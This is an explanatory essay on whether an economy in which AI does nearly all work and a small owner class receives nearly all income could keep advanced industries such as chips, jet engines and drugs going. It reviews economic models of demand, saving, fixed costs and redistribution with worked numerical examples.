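# Could an AI-powered economy serving a small owner class keep advanced industry going?

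## The question and the economics it rests on

Advanced industry is production with long supply chains and large costs that a company must pay before it sells anything. The usual examples are leading-edge chips (those made with the newest and most expensive manufacturing process), jet engines and new drugs. A chipmaker spends billions of dollars on research, design and plant, then earns the money back over an enormous number of sales. Much of the money these industries earn ultimately comes from ordinary people spending their wages, for example on phones that contain the chips or plane tickets that help pay for the engines.

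Suppose AI systems and robots did nearly all the work, and nearly all income went to the few people who owned them. Most of today's customers would then have little to spend. The question is whether the industries that now rely on those customers could keep producing. Whether such a world would be just and how everyone else would live in it are separate questions, because factories could keep making jet engines even if most people were destitute.

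### How such an economy could arise

The scenario assumes full automation, meaning that AI labour (AI systems and the robots they control) can do every job needed for production at lower cost than people. A small owner class owns nearly all AI systems, robots, land and factories, and receives nearly all income. No government taxes this class heavily enough to change that, and most other people have little to spend.

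In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, argue that an economy left to itself could end up close to an AI-powered one serving a small owner class. They begin with how income is divided between labour and capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and everything else used in production. Labour earns wages, and capital earns profits, interest and rent. In a June 2026 interview, Patel said that about 60% of income has gone to labour for a few hundred years.

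Their explanation for that stability is that equipment needs workers to use it. A worker has only two hands, for example, so a third hammer adds little. When a country adds equipment faster than workers, each piece of equipment earns less and each hour of work earns more. Trammell and Patel think this has kept the accumulation of capital from producing runaway inequality. They disagree with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow until a war or some other shock resets it. But a robot that can do everything a worker does doesn't need a worker, so another robot is still useful however many there already are. The share of income going to the owners of capital then rises towards 100%.

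The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. It is the percentage by which they raise their use of capital relative to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. In the standard model with a constant σ, the ratio of capital income to labour income moves in proportion to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K is the quantity of capital and L the quantity of labour. As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income therefore falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. For example, if an economy pays 40% of its income to capital and its capital per worker doubles, the capital share falls to 25% when σ is 0.5. When σ is 2, the share rises to about 49%, and further doublings bring it closer to 100%.

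A high capital share makes incomes unequal only if few people own the capital, and wealth in the United States is already concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the population shares everything equally and the rest have nothing, the Gini is 1 − *p*. Trammell and Patel give US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Fortune (2026) cites a slightly higher wealth figure, 0.77, from the bank UBS's latest report, which also put average wealth per American adult at $696,277 and the median at $68,998.

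Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for ownership of public company shares is above 0.9, since the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares and the poorer half own 1%. They consider this the more relevant figure because poorer households hold much of their wealth as housing, which doesn't help make robots or run data centres.

If capital earned all income and everyone held the same mix of it, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. With ownership of firms counting for more than ownership of houses, it would go higher, and Trammell and Patel use 0.95 to illustrate where it might settle if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Yet even 0.95 corresponds to one person in twenty sharing everything, which in the United States would mean some 17 million people. That is a sizeable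 upper class, and a sizeable market. To get from there to a really small owner class, their argument needs a further step: the rich save more and earn better returns than other people, full automation removes the force that used to correct for this, and over generations nearly everything passes to those who started richest and saved most. (The eventual owners, on this account, would be people selected for not spending their money on themselves, an odd clientele for a maker of consumer goods.)

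### How far the argument reaches

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of σ are well below one, so firms have not found it easy to replace labour with capital. He is right about the past, and Trammell and Patel agree, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that reached the same conclusion for the United States. But they claim that robots will change σ, so old estimates can't settle the dispute.

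Albrecht's other objection is stronger. The capital share can rise without reaching 100%, and he sees only two ways it could get there. One is for capital and labour to become perfect substitutes, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage. The other is for capital to grow without limit relative to labour. That requires σ above one, and the next machine must always earn enough to cover depreciation plus the return savers require, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder, because each new generation of hardware lowers the value of the last. If machines depreciate by 30% a year and savers require 3%, each new machine must return 33% a year, indefinitely. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 70 or 80%.

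Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that fully automated industry could double its physical output roughly every year, which would comfortably clear that bar for as long as the doubling lasted. But Albrecht's intermediate case deserves to be taken seriously because it makes the problem smaller, since workers who receive a fifth of the income of a much larger economy are still a mass market.

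People might also keep earning because customers want a person to do the work, as with musicians or athletes. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Trammell concludes that such work will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income without stopping it, because machines will keep inventing new things for people to spend on instead.

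The scenario considered here also goes beyond Trammell and Patel's argument by assuming that wages, savings and government payments together leave most people with little. A labour share near zero does not by itself make anyone poor. If total income grew a thousandfold and wages grew tenfold, labour's share would collapse while workers grew richer, and Trammell and Patel say that wages could be very high in absolute terms under full automation. The scenario is best read as a hard case, not a forecast. If advanced industry could survive under these conditions, it could presumably survive in milder versions with more paying customers.

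### Fixed costs and the number of buyers

What makes the hard case hard is the fixed cost, a cost that does not depend on how many units a company makes. Research, design, tooling and plant all belong here. Each unit also has a cost of its own in materials, energy and handling, and the margin is what remains of the price after the company has paid that. The break-even volume is the number of units at which the margins have paid back the fixed cost:

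break-even volume = fixed cost ÷ margin per unit

To use round numbers for illustration, a company that makes a product with a fixed cost of $20 billion and a margin of $100 per unit needs to sell 200 million units to break even. If each customer buys one, it needs 200 million customers, which is far more people than any owner class contains.

Now suppose the only customers are 10,000 owners, each with an income of $1 billion a year. To cover the same fixed cost, each would have to contribute $2 million. That is 0.2% of a year's income, equivalent to $100 for someone earning $50,000. The difficulty then seems to disappear, since the money is still there and only the number of people holding it has changed.

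Fixed costs become a problem again in two places, and the first is product variety. Together these owners have $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of what the United States now produces. Launching 500 new products a year, at about $20 billion each in fixed costs, would use all of it and leave nothing for materials or the owners' living expenses. A small, rich owner class could pay for some advanced products. Whether it could pay for anything like the present range depends on its total wealth and on how far automation lowers fixed costs.

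Another problem is that owners must be willing to cover the fixed cost. An owner could cover her share by paying a margin of $2 million on a single unit, or by buying 20,000 units at the ordinary margin of $100. Nobody wants 20,000 phones, but a person who owns data centres may well want 20,000 chips and would consider that a small order. Whether the fixed cost gets covered therefore depends largely on the product and on whether the buyer is a person or a business. Economists call what a seller can earn from a product its market size, and much of the disagreement over the scenario is about whether market size depends on the number of buyers or on their total spending.

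### What industry needs ordinary people for

Ordinary people play three roles in industry today. These roles are easy to confuse in arguments about automation because the same people play all three.

Wages pay for most of what households consume. If that spending disappeared and nothing replaced it, companies across the economy would have unsold goods and idle machines. The replacement wouldn't have to come from many people, because a billion dollars from one buyer keeps as many factories busy as the same amount from a million buyers, provided the one buyer actually spends it, on consumption or on new investment.

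They also supply the number of buyers for each particular product, and here the count does matter. Consider a drug that costs $2 billion to develop, for a disease that strikes one person in a thousand. Among eight billion people there are eight million patients, and a margin of $250 apiece pays for the research. Among 10,000 owners there are ten patients. Each would have to pay $200 million, a fifth of a year's income, and a rich patient needs no more of the drug than a poor one. (The owners could insure one another, which would bring the cost down to $200,000 each. They would then be paying for the chance of needing the drug, and would have to do so for every disease they worried about.)

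The third role is supplying skilled workers, who design engines and find out why a batch of chips has failed. Binder describes the impossibility of manufacturing more workers as the critical limit on physical production up to now. Full automation removes that limit by definition, so the loss of human skills would stop production only if automation were incomplete. Full automation may also shrink the fixed cost, because salaries are a large part of what companies spend on research and design. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, the French economist Gilles Saint-Paul (2025) builds his model around the skilled staff whom AI replaces. In the model, their salaries are the overhead that mass production has to cover, and they are also the middle class that buys its output.

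### Keeping technology running and moving it forward

"Keeping advanced industry going" can mean continuing to make existing kinds of chips and engines, replacing machines as they wear out. It can also include developing better chips and engines. An economy might manage the first without the second.

Break-even arithmetic matters mainly for the second. Once a company has spent its $20 billion on a product, the money is gone however many units it sells, so it makes sense to keep selling as long as the price covers the cost of making each additional unit and keeping the plant open. An existing production line might therefore run for years after a sudden loss of customers, but the loss would have a much larger effect on the decision to start the next one. In a market economy, the profits from selling new goods largely pay for the research behind them, as Trammell notes in the Forethought essay,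 so a company that expects too few sales has no reason to begin.

Even maintaining existing technology costs money, however. A fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) needs replacement parts and pure chemicals from other companies, which have plants and fixed costs of their own. The owners therefore have to keep paying for a whole chain of specialised producers, though they don't have to pay for discovering anything new. Binder's calculation concerns this more modest task, at least at first. He assumes no new technologies and asks how fast automated factories could make more of what American industry made in 2017.

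### Four answers

Two of the main answers hold that the economy needs mass purchasing power. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas attributes to the writers Martin Ford and Jaron Lanier the view that an economy shrinks once its workers have no wages to spend, though he thinks that outcome unlikely. Saint-Paul has the narrower worry that mass-producing a good is profitable only if enough people can afford it, so some industries would lose their market even while others prospered.

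The other two do not rely on mass consumption. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky held that the owners' consumption, together with industry's demand for more machines and materials, could absorb everything an automated economy produced. The Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin (1925) quotes him at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* in order to attack him. Binder argues that automated industry could supply all its own inputs, including robot workers, and grow by reinvesting what it makes.

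## The view that production stops when workers cannot spend

People usually illustrate this view with a story about Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union in the 1950s and 1960s. Henry Ford II shows him round a new automated factory and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. Ford's part is probably a later embellishment. Reuther claimed to have had such a conversation with an unnamed company official. Garson O'Toole of the website Quote Investigator found the earliest trace of the exchange in connection with a union conference on automation in November 1954 (quoted in Lighter, *Quote in the News*, 2014).

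Martin Ford turned the quip into a prediction. In a passage of *The Lights in the Tunnel* that Imas quotes, he wrote that once automation has spread far enough, "an economy driven by mass-market production must ultimately go into decline", because the people who depend on jobs for their income also buy the products. Jaron Lanier made much the same argument in *Who Owns the Future*. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026), Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, asks people in the AI industry who will buy their products once AI has ruined the middle class, and reports that they have no answer.

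This version of the argument leaves out the owners. When a company replaces its workers, the money it used to pay them goes to its owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, starts from Say's Law, the principle that anyone who produces something of value gains the means to buy something of equal value. For production to fall, something has to go wrong with how the income is spent or saved. Economists have modelled two such failures. In one, owners save more than firms are willing to invest, and in the other, people save too little to replace the machines.

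### Owners who already have enough

Imas begins with a parable that Tom Cunningham suggested. On an island, 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The owners provide nets and ladders, and the workers do the work and spend everything they earn. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

Someone then invents nets that fish by themselves. The workers move to the coconut groves, fish become cheaper and output rises. Then someone else invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers have nowhere to go. With no wages, they buy nothing. The only remaining demand is the owners' 200 units a day. The machines could produce 10,000, so the owners have no reason to run the idle ones or build more.

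The formal model keeps the island's central assumption, which is that demand determines output. Firms make what customers will buy and leave the rest of their capacity unused. Consumption has two parts. Baseline consumption does not depend on income, and it rises when prices fall, but only up to the point where people have enough. The other part depends on income through the propensity to consume, which is the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends instead of saving. In the example it is 0.90 for workers and 0.20 for owners. The average for the whole economy, *m*, depends on how much of the income each group receives:

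*m* = 0.90 × labour share + 0.20 × (1 − labour share)

In the simplest version nobody invests, so output equals consumption:

output = baseline consumption + *m* × output

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − *m*)

Before AI, the labour share is 0.60, which makes *m*, the average propensity to consume, 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 0.05, and prices fall by 30%. Because people already have nearly all they want, baseline consumption rises only to 40. *m* falls to 0.235, so output is 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, roughly half its earlier level even though the economy could produce more than ever.

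This happens because one person's spending is another person's income. Before automation, each dollar of baseline consumption supports $2.63 of output because the people who receive it spend most of it again. After automation, most of the money goes to owners, who spend little of it, so each dollar supports only $1.31. Baseline consumption would have to double, to 76.5, to keep output at 100.

The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when goods become cheap. With baseline consumption at 40, output falls if the labour share drops below 57%, so even a mild shift of income away from workers would reduce it. If baseline consumption rose above 80, output would grow even with a labour share of zero.

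The example may also overstate output in an economy where workers have almost nothing. Owners receive about 50 of the 52 units of income and spend only 10 through their propensity to consume. Because the model has no investment, the rest of their income must pay for baseline consumption. If workers do much of that consuming, owners must be lending them money or paying taxes to support them. Without those loans or taxes, workers' baseline consumption would also disappear, and output would fall well below 52.

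### Where the savings go

In real economies, much of what people save pays for investment, which is also spending. Imas therefore adds a version in which output equals consumption plus investment. Before AI, firms invest 15% of output, and the capital stock is worth three times a year's output. After the labour share collapses, to keep output at 100, firms would have to invest more than half of it. He considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments to make. In his example, output drops to about 37, and the capital stock shrinks by a similar proportion.

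He does not show his calculations, but his figures fit an economy with baseline consumption of 23 in which firms keep investing 15% of their output, since 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37. If this is his model, his conclusion depends almost entirely on whether there is a reason for investment to stay at 15% when owners have so much money to invest.

When people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates normally fall until borrowers take up the savings. But rates cannot fall far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. If balancing saving and investment requires a rate below that floor, income falls until owners have less to save. Weak sales then discourage investment further, and the economy settles at a low level of output.

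Would investing half of output really be so hard? Replacing worn-out equipment takes 15 units a year in this example. The other 38 or so would enlarge the capital stock by about 13% a year. In an economy where every machine needs a worker, such growth would soon leave machines standing idle. Under full automation it wouldn't, and if Binder is right that automated industry could double its output every year, it could absorb much more investment than this. So the same technology that causes the excess saving may also provide a use for it. (Whether owners would keep building machines with so few consumers at the end of the chain was already in dispute in Tugan-Baranovsky's day.)

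Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes similar behaviour and gets the opposite outcome. His workers own nothing and spend all their wages, while his capitalists become keener to save as they grow richer. As AI moves income to the capitalists, saving rises and the long-run interest rate falls, which makes it worthwhile to maintain a larger capital stock. That interest rate is

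*R* = ρ ÷ (1 + θ*W*)

where *W* is the capitalists' wealth, ρ measures their impatience and θ the strength of their wish to hold wealth. However large *W* becomes, *R* stays above zero, so the economy never needs a negative interest rate. This follows from the formula he chose, and his numbers are illustrative, so the model establishes only that heavy saving by owners can support a large economy. Nor does the economy get there automatically. Investors must overvalue AI companies for long enough to install the capital, and if prices correct too soon, the economy slides back to where it began.

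Other models rule out a slump by assumption. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that the economy always produces at capacity and that investment takes up whatever people do not consume, so demand cannot fall short. Similarly, a model that fixes investment at 15% of output assumes away the possibility that investment could rise to make up for lost consumption.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that either outcome is possible, depending on policy. Their model also moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to capitalists, who don't. If the central bank does nothing, consumption falls, firms expect weak sales and cut investment, and output declines although productivity has risen. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, output booms, at first because firms invest in the new technology and later because consumption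 grows as well. A slump becomes a risk again in the medium run, when workers' weak consumption may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero. In a column about the paper, Fornaro and Wolf say that they are not predicting a slump, or even calling it the most likely outcome. They suggest subsidising employment to prevent one. Under full automation, such a subsidy would in effect be redistribution, which the hard case excludes.

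### Why firms would automate anyway

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why companies would keep automating even if it destroyed the market for everyone's products. In their illustrative figures, a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same task for $30, so replacing the worker saves the firm $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere, leaving them $70 poorer. Because they spent half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. In an industry of ten equal firms, the firm that replaced the worker bears only $3.50 of that loss, so it automates, and so do the other nine. Each successive task is harder to hand over to AI, which limits how far they go, but with many competitors they automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

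This explains well why foresight offers no protection, but it does not show factories closing. In the basic model, a task yields the same output whether a person or an AI system does it, and firms sell everything they make at whatever price buyers will pay. Lost demand therefore lowers prices and profits but not output. Production would fall only if prices dropped so low that firms shut down.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the loss from each automated task shrinks by the share of the saving that owners spend. In the example, the loss disappears once owners spend half their profits in the industry. They consider such a high share implausible, and I agree for a single industry. But across a whole economy, owners can spend on any product or investment, so half of profits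 is not an unreasonable share.

### Generations that save too little

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2019) describes a slower decline with a different cause. People in its model live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each. They work and save in the first, then spend all their savings in the second. The economy produces "corn", meaning goods that machines make from physical capital and software code, and "prayers", meaning services that only people can provide.

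Code remains in use after the programmers who wrote it are gone, so young programmers compete with code from earlier generations. Suppose a technical advance makes code last longer. Programmers' work becomes more valuable and their pay rises, which draws people away from selling prayers. But as old code accumulates, the economy needs less new code. Programmers go back to selling prayers, the price of prayers falls, and wages decline in both jobs. New capital comes only from what the young save out of their wages, so each generation of low earners leaves the economy with fewer machines.

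In the main simulation, workers save 20% of their wages, and the share of code that survives from one period to the next jumps from zero to 70%. National income rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. By then the economy has over 50% more code and 65% less capital, and wages are 25% lower. When Benzell and colleagues raise the saving rate to 85%, national income ends up 16.8% higher instead. *Robots*, an earlier paper by three of the same four researchers (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda), also found that harm to later generations is more likely when the saving rate is low.

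A simplified version comes closest to production stopping outright. It has one good, and making it requires capital and code in fixed proportions. If a share δ of the code survives each period, the stock of code grows towards 1 ÷ (1 − δ) times what one generation writes, or 3.3 times when δ is 0.7. Programmers' savings do not grow in step, so at some point there may be more code than the capital can use. Extra code is then worthless, wages drop to zero and the young save nothing. The next generation has no capital, and output is zero from then on. The economy escapes this fate only if

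φ × *v* > 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

where φ is the share of wages that people save and *v* is the output that one unit of capital can support.

Kotlikoff describes the mechanism as demand destroying supply, but he means the young generation's demand for capital to carry into old age. His model economy has enough customers for its corn but too few machines, and capital becomes so scarce that the interest rate more than doubles in the main simulation. The same economy could not also have the problem in Imas's model, where savings are so plentiful that the interest rate cannot fall far enough.

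### Bequests and the owners' own savings

The collapse in *Robots Are Us* depends on the old using up their wealth. If they left it to their children, the children would have something to invest even without wages. Economists often model a family as one person who lives forever. In such a model, a shortage of capital raises the return on saving, so people save more and the shortage ends.

Kotlikoff thinks real people behave differently. He sees hardly any evidence that concern for later generations is widespread in rich countries, where older citizens leave behind public debts and environmental damage. That may well be true of most households, but the owner class is a special case. If Trammell and Patel are right about how it forms, it consists of the heirs of the people who saved most. Kotlikoff does consider owners who have more than they can spend in a lifetime, and suggests they might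 move their capital abroad for their descendants to spend over time. That would hurt the country the capital left, but the machines would still exist elsewhere.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when an economy can do without workers' savings, a point they call breakaway. An economy reaches breakaway when the savings of those who own capital and AI labour cover the cost of maintaining existing machines and continuing to automate. It stays there only if each further step in automation adds at least as much to the owners' savings as to the cost of investment. A step can meet this condition even if it lowers total output, provided it moves enough income to the owners.

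Owners don't need to save much to keep existing machines running. In an economy like Imas's, with capital worth three times annual output and 5% of that capital wearing out each year, replacement takes 15% of income. Owners who receive 95% of all income would have to save about 16% of their share to cover this, while the owners in Imas's economy save 80 cents of every extra dollar they receive.

Capital can shrink for other reasons, even when prices adjust freely and demand is sufficient. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation lowers both consumption and the capital stock when it makes existing equipment obsolete quickly and domestic households own little of the resulting profit. Both rise when productivity is higher, obsolescence is slower and ownership is broader. He describes the case in which they fall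 as a stress test. Part of the damage in that case comes from profits leaving the country's households, which matters less if the owner class is the economy in question.

### Whether owners would run out of things to buy

Imas gives four reasons for doubting that AI will shrink the economy. Automation will probably be gradual and incomplete. People keep finding new things to want. Firms that could sell those new things would have a reason to invest. And governments would respond with social insurance, shorter working weeks or public investment funds that pay dividends to citizens.

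The hard case assumes full automation and no redistribution, which rules out the first and last of these. The outcome then depends entirely on what owners do with their money. As evidence of satiation, Imas cites lighting, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much of it. But people spent the money they saved on other things, including air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, so the example is good evidence that people tire of any one product but not that they tire of buying. Imas suggests that rich owners might next want life extension and virtual reality.

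Owners would not have to spend all their income to keep production going. With baseline consumption at 40 and a labour share of 0.05, output in his first example stays at 100 if owners spend 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20. Spending on new machines counts as much as spending on luxuries, because both are purchases of things that industry made. (The economist Michał Kalecki had expressed a similar idea about owners' spending and profits in an equation decades earlier.) Total spending therefore collapses only if owners want neither more goods nor more machines. That may be true of some owners, but it is a strange assumption about a whole class of people who got rich by accumulating capital.

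The island's problem does not depend on fixed costs. Even if a workshop could make a single net at the same unit cost as a factory making thousands, the owners would still want only 200 fish and coconuts a day.

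## The view that mass production needs many buyers

Mass production can disappear even if total spending holds up. Saint-Paul explores this possibility in his paper on AI and oligarchy. Nobody saves in his model, so the island's slump cannot happen there. But money that would make forty people customers if they shared it may make only one customer if a single person holds it, and sales to one customer may not cover a factory's fixed cost. The model builds on a theory of industrialisation that Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published in 1989.

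### One of each, in order of need

Saint-Paul's model ranks goods from most to least necessary, which economists call a hierarchy of needs. Nobody wants more than one unit of any good, so people buy one of each, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. A rich person therefore buys more kinds of goods than a poor person, but the same amount of any good they both buy.

There are two ways to make each good. Anyone can use the old method, which costs c_O per unit, all of it for raw labour (work that takes no training). The modern method costs only c_N per unit but also needs a fixed amount *m* of skilled labour, at wage *w*. For each good, one owner controls the modern method. She charges c_O, because traditional producers would undercut any higher price, and a discount would bring her few extra sales when each customer wants only one unit. The modern method therefore pays only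 if

*x* × (c_O − c_N) ≥ *w* × *m*

where *x* is the share of people who can afford the good and *m* is relative to the size of the population. Every good costs the same, so a person with income *y* can buy *y* ÷ c_O goods.

Saint-Paul works in symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Every worker earns 10 from raw labour, c_O is 2 and c_N is 1. For every 100 workers in the population, each modern factory needs 5 skilled workers, who earn an extra 6. An unskilled worker can afford 5 goods and a skilled worker can afford 8.

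Suppose 40 of the 100 workers are skilled. Goods 1 to 5 each have 100 customers and earn a total margin of 100, while the skilled staff for each good cost 30. Goods 6 to 8 each have only 40 customers, but their margin of 40 per good still covers the staff cost. Modern factories therefore make 8 goods with 5 skilled workers each, which employs all 40. Those workers are also the customers who make goods 6 to 8 worth mass-producing. Only the owners buy goods beyond the eighth, and craftsmen make those by the old method.

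### When software replaces the staff

In the model, AI is software that does the skilled staff's work at almost no cost. If only one owner adopts it, she saves 30 and keeps her customers. If every owner adopts it, the 40 skilled workers lose their extra income and can afford only 5 goods, like everyone else. Modern production of goods 6 to 8 then ends because they have lost all their ordinary customers.

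The owners of goods 1 to 5 still have 100 customers each and no longer pay skilled staff, so their profits rise from 70 to 100 each. Across the economy, total profits rise from 380 to 500.

Five of the eight modern industries in the example survive and prosper, so "collapse" is a strong word for what happens. The other three goods also remain available, because craftsmen can make them for the owners at 2 apiece. That may be realistic for shoes or furniture, but no workshop can make a jet engine by hand at any sensible price. If an advanced industry lost its modern methods, its products would usually become unavailable.

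### What a basic income can restore

Suppose the government taxes profits at a rate *t* and divides the money equally among workers as a basic income, *z*. All workers now have the same income, *l* + *z*, where *l* is what each earns from raw labour. They can afford (*l* + *z*) ÷ c_O goods, and all of those goods have enough customers for mass production. The tax on the profits from those goods has to pay for the basic income, so *z* = *t* × (c_O − c_N) × the number of goods. Together these equations give

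number of mass-produced goods = *l* ÷ (c_O(1 − *t*) + c_N*t*)

With *l* = 10, c_O = 2 and c_N = 1, the results are as follows, with profits again per 100 workers:

| Tax rate | Basic income per worker | Mass-produced goods | After-tax profit per good | Total after-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 50 | 333 |
| 75% | 6 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

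(Fractions of a good make sense because goods in the model form a continuous range.)

Paying out the tax as a basic income generates more tax revenue. At a 50% rate, the government first collects enough from the five surviving industries to give each worker 2.5. Workers spend this on another 1.25 goods, and the owners of the industries that make them pay tax on their profits, which raises the basic income further until it reaches 3.3. At 75%, all eight of the old industries are back, and the top three sell to everyone instead of to 40 people in 100. At 100%, workers receive the entire benefit of the modern method, but owners would seem to have little reason to run a factory.

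### Which owners would share

Saint-Paul assumes that owners hold all the political power and asks whether they would preserve a mass market out of self-interest. The owners' interests conflict. The owner of a necessity, such as good 3, wants AI but no tax to fund a basic income. Everyone already buys her product, so a basic income would cost her money without bringing her any new customers.

The owner of good 8 has no ordinary customers under AI unless the government redistributes. Her ideal tax rate is 75%, the lowest at which workers can afford her product. She would then earn 25, compared with 10 before AI, so her preferred policy would be AI with a 75% tax on everyone's profits.

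But if the government can't collect more than 50%, workers could afford only 6.7 goods, and she would earn nothing. She would do better to block AI, so that skilled workers keep their jobs and continue to buy good 8. Saint-Paul calls this policy post-Fordism and suggests that it may be easier to enforce than redistribution. Owners can evade a profit tax, but without AI they must pay skilled staff to run a factory. This argument holds only if the ban on AI is harder to evade than the tax.

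Saint-Paul proves that with two skill levels, as in this example, any owner in business before AI would choose AI with redistribution over a ban if the government can collect enough tax. With a continuous range of skills, he proves this only for owners near the two ends of the range of mass-produced goods. He searched numerically for exceptions among the owners in between and found none.

### Why lobbying leads to no redistribution

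In practice no single owner is likely to dictate policy, so Saint-Paul considers a second system in which each owner promises the policymaker a payment that depends on the decision. The policymaker chooses the policy that brings the largest total payment. Owners who stand to gain more can offer more, so the chosen policy gives owners the highest total profits.

If nobody expects a tax, the owners of the five necessities gain 30 each from AI, so together they could offer the policymaker up to 150 to allow it. The owners of goods 6 to 8 would lose their businesses, which earn only 10 each, so together they could offer at most 30 to stop it. The policymaker allows AI, and the number of mass-produced goods falls from 8 to 5.

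If owners expect AI to come with a 50% tax, necessity producers switch to opposing it, because their profits would fall from 70 to 50. Producers of goods just above the fifth switch to supporting it, because workers with a basic income could afford their products and their profits would rise from 10 to 50. The opponents would lose 113 in total and the supporters would gain 67, so the policymaker blocks AI. In this example, the policymaker's decision changes at a tax rate of about 39%.

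When lobbying also determines the tax, the rate falls to zero. *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchiy* (Saint-Paul, 2024), a set of slides on the same model, explains that this happens because a dollar given to the people cannot generate more than a dollar of extra profit. Here it generates 50 cents, because workers spend it on half a unit of a good that sells for $2 and costs $1 to make. Owners as a class therefore lose 50 cents on every dollar they give away. A luxury producer can still come out ahead, because other owners pay most of the tax that creates her customers, but they can outbid her in lobbying.

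One reason to take the hard case seriously is that owners in this model would not share their income to keep their customers, even though they sell to ordinary people. A government-imposed basic income would not end the race to automate that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, because replacing each worker would still save just as much. They conclude that only a tax on automation itself would work.

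Saint-Paul's lobbying result can change if owners enjoy running a business for its own sake. Suppose each owner values staying in business as much as an extra profit of *v*. Blocking AI is then worth 380 + 8*v* to the owners as a group, and AI without a tax is worth 500 + 5*v*. Blocking is worth more if *v* is above 40, which is more than the luxury producers originally earned. Some founders probably feel this way about their companies.

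### Leaving out what owners buy

In the untaxed AI economy, the owners receive 500 and the workers 1,000, so a third of all spending comes from owners. Yet none of it supports a modern factory. Saint-Paul assumes that owners are vanishingly few and buy an endless range of goods, so their purchases of any one good are negligible. All their money goes to craftsmen. (The accounts balance only if it does. The modern factories employ half the raw labour, and the other half makes things by hand for the owners.)

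Suppose there is one owner for every 800,000 workers, or 10,000 owners among eight billion people. Before AI, the fixed cost of each good was 30 per 100 workers, which is 240,000 per owner. If only owners buy the good and they pay the usual price of 2, each contributes a margin of 1. AI would have to reduce the fixed cost to 1/240,000 of its old level for the modern method to break even.

But the owners could afford a much higher price. Even if AI cost as much as the staff it replaced, each owner would receive about 2.8 million from the sale of necessities. Together they could pay the old fixed cost of 11 more goods. Before AI, skilled workers' demand had supported only three goods beyond the necessities.

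Two features of the model stop the owners from spending their money this way. The old method limits the price of every good to 2. All goods are also equally desirable, so an owner has no reason to pay 240,000 for good 6 when she could buy good 9 for 2. Neither feature fits advanced industry very well. A new cancer drug has no handmade version to limit its price, and a patient would not accept other goods in its place.

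Foellmi and Zweimüller (2016), in *Is Inequality Harmful for Innovation and Growth?*, keep the assumption that people buy at most one unit of each good, but let firms choose any price up to the cost of the old method. In their model, some firms sell to everyone at a low price, while others sell only to richer people at a high price, and both kinds of firm earn the same profit.

In this model, more inequality can either help or hurt innovation. If the rich already buy every modern good, their extra income goes to traditional products, and the market for new products shrinks. If they don't yet buy every modern good, they will pay more for the next one, which makes it more profitable to develop. When the modern method is far cheaper than the old one, firms have more room to raise prices, so higher inequality tends to increase prices and margins. When the two methods cost nearly the same, giving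 more money to the poor speeds up growth.

The gap is about as large as it can be for chips and jet engines, because there is no old method of making them. That favours the view that a few rich buyers could support such industries. But Foellmi and Zweimüller study an economy in which everyone earns wages and many firms sell to the whole population, so their result doesn't establish that 10,000 people would be enough.

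### What the rich buy today

Owners might still prefer handmade things. Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026) offer some evidence on this in *The Innovation Engel Curve*. (An Engel curve plots how spending on something changes with income.) They matched the sellers in 2.1 billion transactions, made by about 604,000 American households between 2015 and 2019, to patent records. They then scored each household based on the patents of the firms where it spent its money.

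By this measure, the spending of the richest 1% was 22 to 35% less innovation-intensive than other people's, depending on how the researchers counted patents. Households in the top 1% by spending also spent about 30% of their budgets on luxury firms' products, compared with less than 1% for everyone else. Part of that gap comes from how luxury was defined, because a firm counted as luxury if it made more than half its sales to the top 1%.

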